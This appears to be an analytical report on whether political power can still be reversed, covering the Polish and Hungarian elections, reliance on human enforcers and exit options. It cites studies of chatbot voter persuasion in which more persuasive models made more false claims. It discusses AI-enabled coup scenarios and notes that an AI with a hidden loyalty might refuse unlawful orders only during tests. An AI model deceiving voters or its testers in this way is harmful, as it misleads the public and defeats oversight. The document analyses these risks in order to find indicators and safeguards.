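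Two recent elections, in Poland and Hungary, tested whether voters can still remove a government when their country scores low on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. Poland's score fell from about 0.83 in 2010 to about 0.49 in 2020, the largest drop in the world over that decade. Hungary's fell even lower, from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2023, when the EU average was about 0.73, according to EPICENTER's *Autocracy Playbook* (2026). V-Dem's report of March 2026 classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy, according to IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*. In an electoral autocracy, several parties compete, but the elections do not meet democratic standards.

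Both governments lost and left office. In October 2023, Poland's Law and Justice party came first but won only 194 of 460 seats, and an opposition coalition with 248 seats took office two months later. In April 2026, a month after V-Dem's report, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party lost power in Hungary after 16 years. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, and Magyar became prime minister in May.

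The winners differed greatly in their power to undo what their predecessors had done. Poland's new government took control of public broadcasting and regained access to frozen EU funds. But overriding a presidential veto takes three fifths of the votes, or 276 if every member votes, and the coalition was 28 short. The president was an ally of Law and Justice, and in 2025 voters elected another ally of the party to succeed him. Attempts to reverse the previous government's changes to the courts have largely stalled.

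Magyar has moved much faster. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) attributes this to his constitutional majority and high public trust. Heitzer's *Ungarn* (2026) reports that by August he had forced out Orbán loyalists, including the head of state, and ordered a pause in public broadcasting. The country with the lower score therefore proved easier to change. A two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament requires 133 of 199 seats. With 132, Tisza would have faced an unsympathetic president and a constitution it could not amend alone. Tisza benefited in 2026 from Orbán's own electoral law, which gave large bonuses to the leading party.

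Low scores in Poland and Hungary did not mean lock-in, but they reflected real disadvantages that the opposition needed a larger share of the vote to overcome. These two cases are of interest because the government lost, so they can't show how often low scores are false alarms. In Belarus and Nicaragua, which score much lower, rulers have held elections without giving up power. Poland and Hungary also belong to the EU, which put financial pressure on both governments.

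A separate measure should cover what a new government could undo. Analysts can count the laws that need more than a simple majority to change and the senior officials whose terms run past the next election. This information is public, and a sudden increase in either count shortly before an election would be a clear warning.

Hungary also shows how a successful reversal can create a new risk. Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026) reports that Fidesz governed with a two-thirds majority for 14 years in total, and Tisza now has the same power. Tisza plans a more proportional electoral system that would make such majorities harder to win, according to HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026). The reform would constrain future governments, but a future opposition would also be less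 likely to win the majority that let Magyar act so quickly.

### What AI could change

AI could lower the chance that a government is voted out by persuading voters on a large scale. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video ads tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

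*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. The more persuasive models tended to make more false claims.

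Participants in studies of chatbot persuasion agree to have the conversation, whereas most voters avoid political messages. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for this difference in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign ads and estimated that they cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they judged ordinary campaigning much easier to scale up. The models in all of these experiments are now well out of date, so current systems may do better.

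The number of people reached probably matters more than how persuasive each conversation is. Suppose a chatbot talks to a tenth of the electorate and wins over 4% of those voters, and 40% of the effect lasts until election day. Then 0.16% of all voters switch sides and the lead changes by 0.32 points, enough to decide only a very close race. If 80% of voters used the same biased assistant right up to election day, the lead would change by 6.4 points, slightly more than the handicap in the earlier example of a biased map. Useful indicators would therefore be the share of voters who rely on each assistant and the results of regular tests for political bias.

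Targeted suppression can keep people from voting without changing anyone's mind. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, a political consultant sent thousands of voters a call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. The call's effect on turnout is unknown, and researchers can hardly run an experiment that keeps people from voting in a real election. Election authorities could instead log false voting instructions and mass challenges to voter registrations, and compare turnout in the affected areas with turnout in similar areas.

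Another concern is that a government may be able to use AI systems that its opponents cannot. Open-weight models limit this advantage to a few months if the opposition can afford to run them, but not if the government has access to systems that companies haven't released. The 2026 US midterms showed unequal use of AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that about 90% of the AI-generated ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The Democrats had similar tools but largely avoided fabricated attack videos, according to *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

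The use of AI in political ads grew quickly. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) had tracked $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated ads (*We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI, and total spending had reached $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Researchers may have missed others, because more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

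Deck's final figure of $187 million is more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies campaigns spent at most about $62,000 that cycle. Almost any real use would have looked like explosive growth from so small a base. Campaigns also spent the money mainly on showing the ads, so the total is a poor measure of how much of each ad was AI-made.

None of these figures measures an effect on votes. The party whose allies used AI most lost both houses, but it might have lost by more without the ads, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show AI-made ads in some randomly chosen areas and conventional ads with the same message and budget in others, then compare the results.

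## How much does enforcement still depend on human cooperation?

A government that loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers, police officers and officials would not help it stay. This dependence also limits governments between elections, since an order to arrest journalists has no effect unless someone carries it out.

### The argument

Even dictators have needed many people to fight, administer and produce for them. Davidson and colleagues argue that those people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders has restrained rulers throughout history. AI systems that outperform human experts could replace those people, and a ruler could have the systems built to obey no one else. The ruler would then no longer need anyone's cooperation, even if the laws and the powers of courts and parliaments had not changed.

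The claim that AI could replace soldiers and officials is a forecast. Davidson and colleagues say this would require AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, along with robots that can do everything a soldier does. In one of their scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives first. Officials resign in protest, but this gives them little leverage because the AI can do their jobs.

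### Refusing is easier in company

On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready, but the crowd was far larger than expected, no clear order came from Berlin, and the local commanders held their forces back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991, Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, some tank crews joined its defenders, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

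Coups and crackdowns are partly coordination problems. An officer who refuses orders may go to prison if no one else refuses, but may end up on the winning side if the whole army does, so everyone tries to guess what the others will do. Davidson and colleagues think mature democracies have few coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

A simple model shows what automation could do to such expectations. Suppose ten units are told to fire on a crowd. One would refuse on its own, another after seeing one refusal, another after seeing two, and so on up to a unit that needs to see nine. Refusal spreads until all ten have refused. Now suppose the government replaces one unit with obedient machines.

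| Unit replaced | Units that refuse |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| The one that needs to see nine refusals | 9 |
| The one that needs to see four refusals | 4 |
| The one that would refuse alone | 0 |

In each of the last three rows, the government has automated 10% of its force. The automated share is therefore a poor indicator unless observers also know which units the machines replaced. A ruler would have reason to replace the least reliable units first.

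### What the defection data show

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to end a regime or an occupation, or to secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study counted only large-scale breakdowns in the security forces' execution of orders as defections. Among nonviolent campaigns, such defections multiplied the odds of success over failure by about 46, which would raise a 20% chance of success to 92%. Among violent campaigns, defections had no statistically significant effect.

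The figure of 46 probably overstates how much refusal matters. Soldiers also abandon governments that are already falling, and Stephan and Chenoweth warn that their data cannot establish causation because the data do not track the order of events. The data also leave out movements that governments crushed before anyone noticed them. About 48% of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large defections in the security forces. In many of the 1989 revolutions, civilians and officials, rather than security forces, may have withdrawn their support.

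In *Disaggregating Defection* (2025), Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates found that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more common in violent campaigns. Shirking is hard to count, because an officer who arrives late or fails to find a suspect leaves no record of having refused. An automated system would remove this resistance without anyone having measured how common it was.

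Researchers have also tried to predict defection from how governments divide their security forces into specialised bodies, as Dworschak (2020) does in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*. According to a summary in Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection during a campaign in an average country is 76% with minimal specialisation and 14% with a moderate amount. But Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found defection more likely under rulers who had used many different methods to protect themselves from their own forces. Dividing the forces is one of the usual methods, so the two results are hard to reconcile, and the structure of the forces does not yet reliably predict whether soldiers will obey.

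### How many refusals would stop an order?

The number of people who would have to refuse an order is easier to estimate than the number who are willing to. An order that needs at least m of the N people available fails once N − m + 1 refuse. For a police force of 1,000 ordered to clear a square, that is 1,001 − m officers, where m is the minimum needed to clear it.

| Officers needed | Refusals that would stop the order |
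|---|---|
| 800 | 201 |
| 400 | 601 |
| 100 | 901 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

If a police force of 1,000 needs 800 officers to suppress a protest, the protesters can prevent it by winning over about a fifth of the force. If drones and cameras reduce the number needed to 100, the protesters have to win over about nine tenths. The police could still employ 1,000 people, so staff numbers alone would not reveal the change.

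Most orders also pass through several essential steps, and a failure at any one of them stops the order. A step that takes fewer refusals to block can still be less likely to fail. Suppose one order needs 800 of 1,000 officers, so 201 refusals stop it, while a drone order needs four of the six operators in a control room, so three refusals stop it. If each person independently has a 25% chance of refusing, the first order almost certainly fails, but the operators stop the drones only 17% of the time. If the ruler picks six operators who each have a 5% chance of refusing, that falls to about 0.2%. An indicator should therefore record both how many people are at the narrowest step and who chooses them.

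### How Robodebt ran and what stopped it

Automated enforcement does not need advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove they had not under-reported their income, and it demanded repayment from anyone who failed to do so.

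Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Robodebt would average the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and infer A$1,000 of hidden income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, even though the student had reported everything correctly. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) notes that people needed payslips to challenge such a debt, and that the scheme went back as far as 2010. It also quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in the main automated phase.

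In 2014, before the scheme began, officials in the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official had intentionally misled the department while preparing it. Public criticism led to a pause in January 2017. Another official then intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme followed the law, and the demands resumed. The demands stopped only after the government's chief legal adviser found in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful and a court case that November reached a similar result.

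By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government later cancelled the averaged debts and repaid what it had collected. Murray and colleagues put the scheme's net cost at A$565 million.

Robodebt only partly supports the cooperation argument. An official looking at the student's file might have noticed that the job ended halfway through the year, and thousands of such doubts could have slowed the scheme. But BTW Media reports that later versions involved more staff, and the unlawful debts continued. Robodebt ended because people could see that they had received a demand, courts would hear them and the government accepted the law. A secret scheme, or one run by a government that ignored its courts, would have been much harder to stop.

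### Measuring review and appeal

By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Twenty reviewers working 30 hours a week could have spent at most 1.8 minutes on each. Spending 20 minutes on every notice would have taken at least 222 reviewers. Outsiders can do the same calculation for any agency that publishes its staffing and the number of decisions it makes. The result shows whether staff have time to review each decision carefully, which can't be judged from an agency's claim that humans check every one.

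Two other indicators are the share of decisions that no human reviews and how often reviewers overrule the system. Override rates mean little without planted errors to test the reviewers, but a rate that falls as the workload rises suggests that reviewers have stopped looking closely.

Appeal statistics can mislead in a different way. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 40,000 are wrong. If 2% of the people wrongly penalised appeal and 70% of them win, the appeals process overturns 560 decisions. It has corrected only 1.4% of the errors, despite its 70% success rate. A low success rate could mean either that the decisions were good or that people lacked the documents to challenge them. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes that the Robodebt letters did not explain how the debts arose, so recipients could not tell whether they were wrong. Independent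 auditors should therefore recheck a random sample of decisions, including uncontested ones, and compare the errors they find with the number corrected on appeal.

### What public records cover

Britain and the Netherlands publish registers of government algorithms, and civilian agencies in the United States publish inventories of their AI uses. These records help outsiders find systems, but a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and a program that cuts off benefits each count as one entry. The entries seldom include the number of decisions a system makes or how often staff overrule it. An inventory limited to AI would probably also have left out Australia's Robodebt scheme, because the scheme only divided and compared numbers.

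The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell the public in plain language where they use automated decision-making, and publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine. It also recommended that a body with auditing powers monitor the systems. The commission wanted the tribunal that hears appeals to publish important first-instance rulings on benefits. In 2017, some tribunal members had rejected debts based on averaged income, and publishing those decisions could have warned the public early.

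International data on surveillance are crude. The Carnegie Endowment's AI Global Surveillance Index found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. It recorded whether a country had the technology, which is only weak evidence of how many officers the technology had replaced.

Secrecy is greatest in the fields where refusal matters most. The American inventories exclude intelligence agencies and national security systems. People whom an algorithm places on a secret watch list are not notified and cannot appeal, so there are no appeal statistics. Outsiders can sometimes use arrests, fines or searches per employee instead, because a sharp rise suggests that each action involves less human judgement. But a rise could also reflect better equipment or a change in crime, and secret services may not publish even these totals.

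### Human involvement in military decisions

Rules on autonomous weapons usually don't specify how much human involvement they require. A 2023 US Defense Department directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets the department decide what is appropriate.

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi on military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first describes it as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then says that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower and could leave thousands of smaller strikes to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained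 how the understanding will work. Voice of America reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks.

The two countries' earlier statement on nuclear weapons had a firmer basis. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that China did not sign a non-binding pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, which about 60 countries adopted in Seoul in September 2024. Two months later, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should decide whether to use these weapons, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that the Chinese government's summary echoed the White House on this point. The two countries may have a place to discuss the new understanding, since Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

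Even if both countries comply, one person may be enough to meet the requirement. If that person is the leader who wants the attack, nobody below them can refuse. The understanding could reduce the risk of a machine starting a war by itself, but it would not preserve soldiers' ability to stop a leader. It also does not mention police or domestic surveillance.

### Would people have refused anyway?

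Human enforcers have often obeyed terrible orders. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 26 of 40 participants followed an experimenter's instructions to keep giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum voltage. In 1989, a few months before Leipzig, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and the troops went in. Robodebt's officials also mostly complied. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commissioner on "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers".

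This is a good reason not to treat a large human workforce as proof of restraint, but an unreliable check can still be valuable. If refusal has a 20% chance of stopping each abusive order, a ruler who gives five such orders has a 67% chance of being stopped at least once. The chance would be lower if the ruler dismissed disloyal officers after each attempt. But the prospect of refusal may deter the ruler from giving the order at all, much as an effective court can deter a proposal.

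Refusing orders can also obstruct legitimate governments, as it did in the 1950s when officials in the American South resisted court orders to desegregate schools. A decline in human discretion is therefore most worrying where courts and voters have little power to correct the people giving the orders.

### Could AI systems refuse instead?

An AI system has no family or pension for a ruler to threaten, so it might resist an unlawful order more firmly than a frightened conscript. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, but they also explain why this may fail. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities themselves may disagree about what is legal, and a system may not know enough about the situation to judge. A leader could use other AI systems to write a persuasive legal justification. Developers currently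 build military AI to follow instructions and leave judgments about legality to its human operators, and commanders may not want weapons that can refuse their orders.

Machines also vary less than soldiers. A thousand soldiers each decide whether to obey an order, though they influence one another, while a thousand copies of one model are likely to respond in the same way. A refusal would then extend to every copy, but so would obedience if someone retrained the model or found an argument it accepts.

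Buying AI models from several suppliers helps when an operation needs more than one of them to cooperate, but not when any one is enough. Suppose three independently built models each have a 70% chance of refusing to take part. An operation that needs all three goes ahead 2.7% of the time, compared with 30% if it needs only one particular model. If any one of the three can carry out the operation alone, it goes ahead about 66% of the time. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for a successful coup when other forces stayed out of the way. They therefore recommend that militaries use several suppliers and that no single person be able to direct enough AI systems to seize power.

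The most useful measures for an automated force would be the largest share that one person can command and the number of people who must approve a change to its instructions. Independent examiners could also issue unlawful orders in exercises and count how often the systems refuse, though a system with a hidden loyalty might refuse only during the test. Armed forces would keep most of these results secret, so somebody outside the chain of command, such as a legislative committee, would need the right to see them.

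## Can citizens, firms and users still leave?

An exit option is a real possibility of leaving a state, supplier or service for an alternative. People who can neither vote a government out nor count on its officials to refuse orders may still be able to move abroad. Similarly, a company can drop a supplier, and an individual can stop using a service. Those who leave undo the arrangement for themselves, and the fear of losing them may persuade whoever is in charge to change it for everyone.

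### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of how leaving and complaining interact. It uses "exit" for leaving an organisation that is getting worse and "voice" for speaking up to put it right. A company can learn from falling sales that something is wrong, but it needs complaints to learn what the problem is. Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, stops people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives complaints time to work.

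A threat to leave can strengthen a complaint only if the organisation needs the person complaining. A state that replaces taxes on wages with taxes on AI profits loses less revenue when workers emigrate, so automation could weaken exit as a form of pressure even if every border stayed open. An exit indicator should therefore be paired with a measure of what the organisation would lose, such as the share of its revenue that comes from the people who might leave.

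Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Suppose 30 of a school's 200 families are willing to campaign for better teaching, and the head will give in if at least 20 campaign. If a private school opens and attracts 15 of the 30, the campaign fails, although the school has lost only 7.5% of its families.

### East Germany, 1961 and 1989

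About three million people left East Germany between 1949 and August 1961, when the government closed the last easy route by building the Berlin Wall. In September 1989 Hungary let East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands fled within weeks. Protests in Leipzig grew at the same time. Lohmann counts demonstrations there on 13 consecutive Mondays from September 25, peaking at more than 300,000 people on November 6, three days before the Wall opened.

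Hirschman's theory had treated exit and voice mainly as alternatives. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) acknowledged that the two had combined to bring down the East German regime, and that the sociologist Detlef Pollack had pointed out the conflict with the theory. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted to get out, while others shouted that they were staying. Activists later told Hirschman that the second slogan also meant "you won't get rid of us".

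Pfaff argues in *Exit Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, using detailed protest data, that mass flight gave protesters a focal point. Trains full of refugees showed those who stayed how many others were unhappy, much as one army unit's refusal to follow orders can encourage the next. But the timing does not prove that flight caused the protests, because the Soviet Union had stopped propping up its allies by force, which made both leaving and demonstrating less dangerous.

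### Measures for citizens

A citizen who wants to emigrate needs permission to leave, a country that will admit them and a way to take their savings. V-Dem's experts rate freedom of foreign movement for each country, but a national rating can miss bans on particular people. China jailed the artist Ai Weiwei in 2011 and withheld his passport until 2015, according to *How authoritarian governments decide who emigrates*. A count of people under exit bans would include such cases, if the government published it.

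Passport rankings, a popular measure of where people can go, cover only short visits. In early 2026, Singaporeans could visit about 190 destinations without arranging a visa in advance, and Afghans about 25. A better measure would count the states that would let a person with typical qualifications live and work there. That number could fall without any change in the person's own country if AI reduced the demand for foreign workers.

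Limits on moving money can make permission to leave almost worthless. China's ordinary quota lets each person buy $50,000 of foreign currency a year. Under that quota, a couple who sold a flat for $500,000 would need five years to convert the proceeds.

The lowest of the three scores is a better guide than their average because a person needs all three conditions. Someone with full freedom to leave, full freedom to move assets and a 10% chance of admission anywhere would average 70%, but has at most a 10% chance of emigrating legally.

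### What cloud customers show about firms

The best data on switching come from cloud computing, through which many companies also get their AI models. *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, found that less than 1% of customers switch providers each year.

A low rate may not mean that customers are content. The CMA found that many customers thought the costs of switching or of using several clouds outweighed the benefits, and that Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* found in 2023 that providers competed mainly for customers who were moving to the cloud for the first time. Generous offers to new customers are therefore poor evidence that existing customers can leave.

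One barrier is the egress fee, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft agreed in March to drop these fees for at least 180 days for British customers who switch. In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) say that ending such fees does no harm but helps little.

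Whether they are right depends on the customer. Suppose a company stores 1,000 terabytes, pays $50 per terabyte to move them, and needs ten engineers for six months at $15,000 a month each to rebuild its software. The transfer fee is $50,000 and the engineering costs $900,000, so waiving the fee would cut the total by about 5%. With ten times as much data and the same software, it would cut the total by about 36%. The CMA warns in *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* that its own estimates probably understate the burden on data-heavy work, partly because they assume a single transfer. Some customers have to run both clouds while they move.

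AI may make it easier to leave. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least to some degree. If they cut that work by 80% in the first example, the total cost would fall from $950,000 to $230,000. There are no figures yet showing that coding agents have increased switching rates. In October 2026 the CMA said that Amazon and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching*, 2026). In November it was still asking developers how easily they could move (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

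### The EU's right to switch

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 12, 2025. It also binds providers outside the EU that serve customers inside it, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*. According to Linklaters' *EU – The "Data Act"*, the contract may require no more than two months' notice, and the provider then has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if that is technically unfeasible. Leaving can therefore take about three months, or about nine if the provider needs the full extension.

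Providers may charge only the direct costs of switching until January 12, 2027, and nothing after that. However, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (2025), they can still impose proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and can charge for data transfers when a customer uses several clouds in parallel. A company that keeps a second cloud running as an exit option may therefore keep paying for data transfers.

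A right to take data away also does not guarantee that a customer's applications will work with the new provider. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks only infrastructure providers have any duty to see that they do. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* adds that the law does not make clear which services it covers, or whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early rather than only move the data. Many companies that sell software over the internet, including AI products, cannot be sure whether the rules apply to them.

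The EU is already revising the law. A compromise text that Greenberg Traurig analysed would exempt smaller providers and providers of heavily customised services from most of the switching duties under contracts signed by September 12, 2025. Providers that sell infrastructure would not qualify. The text would also write the permission for termination penalties into the law's main text. The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) forecasts that the European Parliament will settle its position in February 2027, so the ban on charges should take effect before the rules are final.

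The Data Act lets the European Commission set up a system to monitor switching charges. The system would produce a useful official series on these charges, but it would not record how many customers tried to leave, how many succeeded or how long they took.

Exit drills can supply that information. EU rules already require banks and insurers to have exit plans for critical technology suppliers and to test them. An insurer could send 5% of its claims to a second AI model for a week and record the cost, the delay and the share of claims handled to its usual standard. The drill would expose problems that a written plan can miss, such as instructions that work well only with the old model, or a customised model that the supplier will not release. It would test whether the insurer can move to another AI supplier, but not whether it can work without AI.

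### Why counting suppliers misleads

If a company uses three AI models through one cloud, the cloud provider can cut off all three, even though the company appears to have three suppliers. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable during a year, the cloud has a 5% chance, and these events are independent. The company would have a 0.1% chance of losing all three models if it bought them separately, but about a 5.1% chance if it bought them through the cloud. The CMA found a similar pattern in software platforms, where many sellers rely on the infrastructure of a few large providers.

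A more honest measure is the smallest number of parties whose refusal would leave the customer with nothing.

| Arrangement | Models | Refusals that would close every exit |
|---|---|---|
| Three models through one cloud | 3 | 1 (the cloud provider) |
| Three models through three clouds, all under one government | 3 | 1 (the government) |
| The same, plus an open-weight model on the company's own machines in another country | 4 | 2 (both governments) |

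Governments do use this power, as the United States did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to a Microsoft email account after American sanctions, although Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. The court later chose to move to German open-source software. A second American supplier would not have reduced the risk of losing service because of American sanctions.

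### Measures for individual users

Most large chatbot services let users download their conversations. Testers can check how useful the download is by loading it into a rival service and seeing whether the new assistant can continue a long project. European data protection law gives people a right to move the data they provided, but regulators do not read it as covering what a company has inferred about them. Users who switch may therefore be unable to take the profile their old assistant has built up.

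Some users consider no other model equivalent to the one they use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some grieving for the model as they would for a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found both emotional attachment and practical dependence, the latter in people who had built their work around the model. Suddenly losing the choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. We can't tell from these posts how common attachment is, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post.

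Julian De Freitas and colleagues found a similar reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). After the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users felt their companion had become someone else and mourned the original. The app was still available, so a count of available services would have shown no loss.

Attachment works here much as loyalty does in Hirschman's theory. It made people slow to leave OpenAI, but it also made them complain loudly enough to get GPT-4o back. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because only paying customers could choose the model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

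People also need to be able to get work, benefits and medical care without dealing with an AI system. A legal right to a human alternative may be of little use if the alternative takes six months. Testers could apply for the same benefit through the AI system and through the human alternative, then compare how many succeed and how long they wait. The number of employers can mislead in the same way as the number of suppliers. If 90 of a town's 100 employers use the same screening system, an applicant it always rejects has only ten employers left.

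### Who leaves and who stays

Exit options may do harm if only a minority has them. Hirschman argued that letting a talented few rise out of a poor group can make the domination of the rest more secure than strict separation would. *How authoritarian governments decide who emigrates* offers some support from East Germany. It draws on more than 20,000 pages of emigration applications and finds that active opponents were more likely to get permission to leave, but also more likely to be punished for applying. Leaving was easier for pensioners and harder for professionals. The regime could therefore get rid of critics while keeping the workers it needed.

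Hirschman had faced this problem himself, as one of the young Jews who left Germany after Hitler came to power. *Can refugee speak* (Heins 2020) recounts that he later traced his book to a repressed sense of guilt about the weakened community they left behind. But he also thought that effective protest had been impossible by then, whether people stayed or left, and emigration cannot weaken protest that the government has already suppressed.

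The East German record also does not suggest that stopping people from leaving restores their voice. The country's largest uprising before 1989 came in June 1953, when people could still leave through Berlin. After the Wall went up in 1961, there was no protest on that scale until 1989. Fear of the police and of Soviet tanks explains much of this, so the comparison is rough. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that exit is often the only collective action available to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. The objection that exit weakens voice seems strongest where departures are slow, quiet and selective, and weakest where they are sudden and visible, as in 1989.

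An average can hide differences in who is able to leave. If everyone in the richest tenth of a population can leave but only 5% of the others can, the average is 14.5%, the same as in a country where 14.5% of every group can leave. The rich people who leave are also likely to include many whom officials would have listened to. Large cloud customers are more likely than small ones to use several providers, so a supplier could retain them with private discounts and ignore everyone else. Measures of exit should therefore include separate figures for the least mobile groups.

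### Intentions and departures

Surveys are the cheapest way to measure exit, but people may say they would leave when they can't or won't. In Gallup's worldwide polling for 2023, about 16% of adults said they would like to move permanently to another country, while only about 4% of the world's people live outside the country of their birth. Some of that gap reflects closed borders and some reflects people who would never have gone, but the answers alone don't show how much is due to each. Opp's *Exit, Voice, and Collective Action* tested Hirschman's theory with people's intentions to migrate, which are a reasonable sign of discontent but do not show that anyone could leave.

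People who have considered leaving are likely to know more about the obstacles than people who have not. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* therefore allows for giving more weight to customers who have considered switching. Actual departures are stronger evidence, because each one proves that somebody overcame every obstacle. As with other attempts at reversal, a low number of departures is ambiguous, and it may also mean that people already got what they wanted by threatening to leave. Comparing completed departures with formal attempts to leave removes some of this ambiguity.

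Even the success rate of attempts to leave is misleading where trying is dangerous. If 1,000 people want to leave a country but only ten dare to apply and eight get permission, the success rate is 80%. A confidential survey could count the other 990, so intentions are still worth recording in countries that punish people for applying.

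## Can AI systems still be withdrawn once society relies on them?

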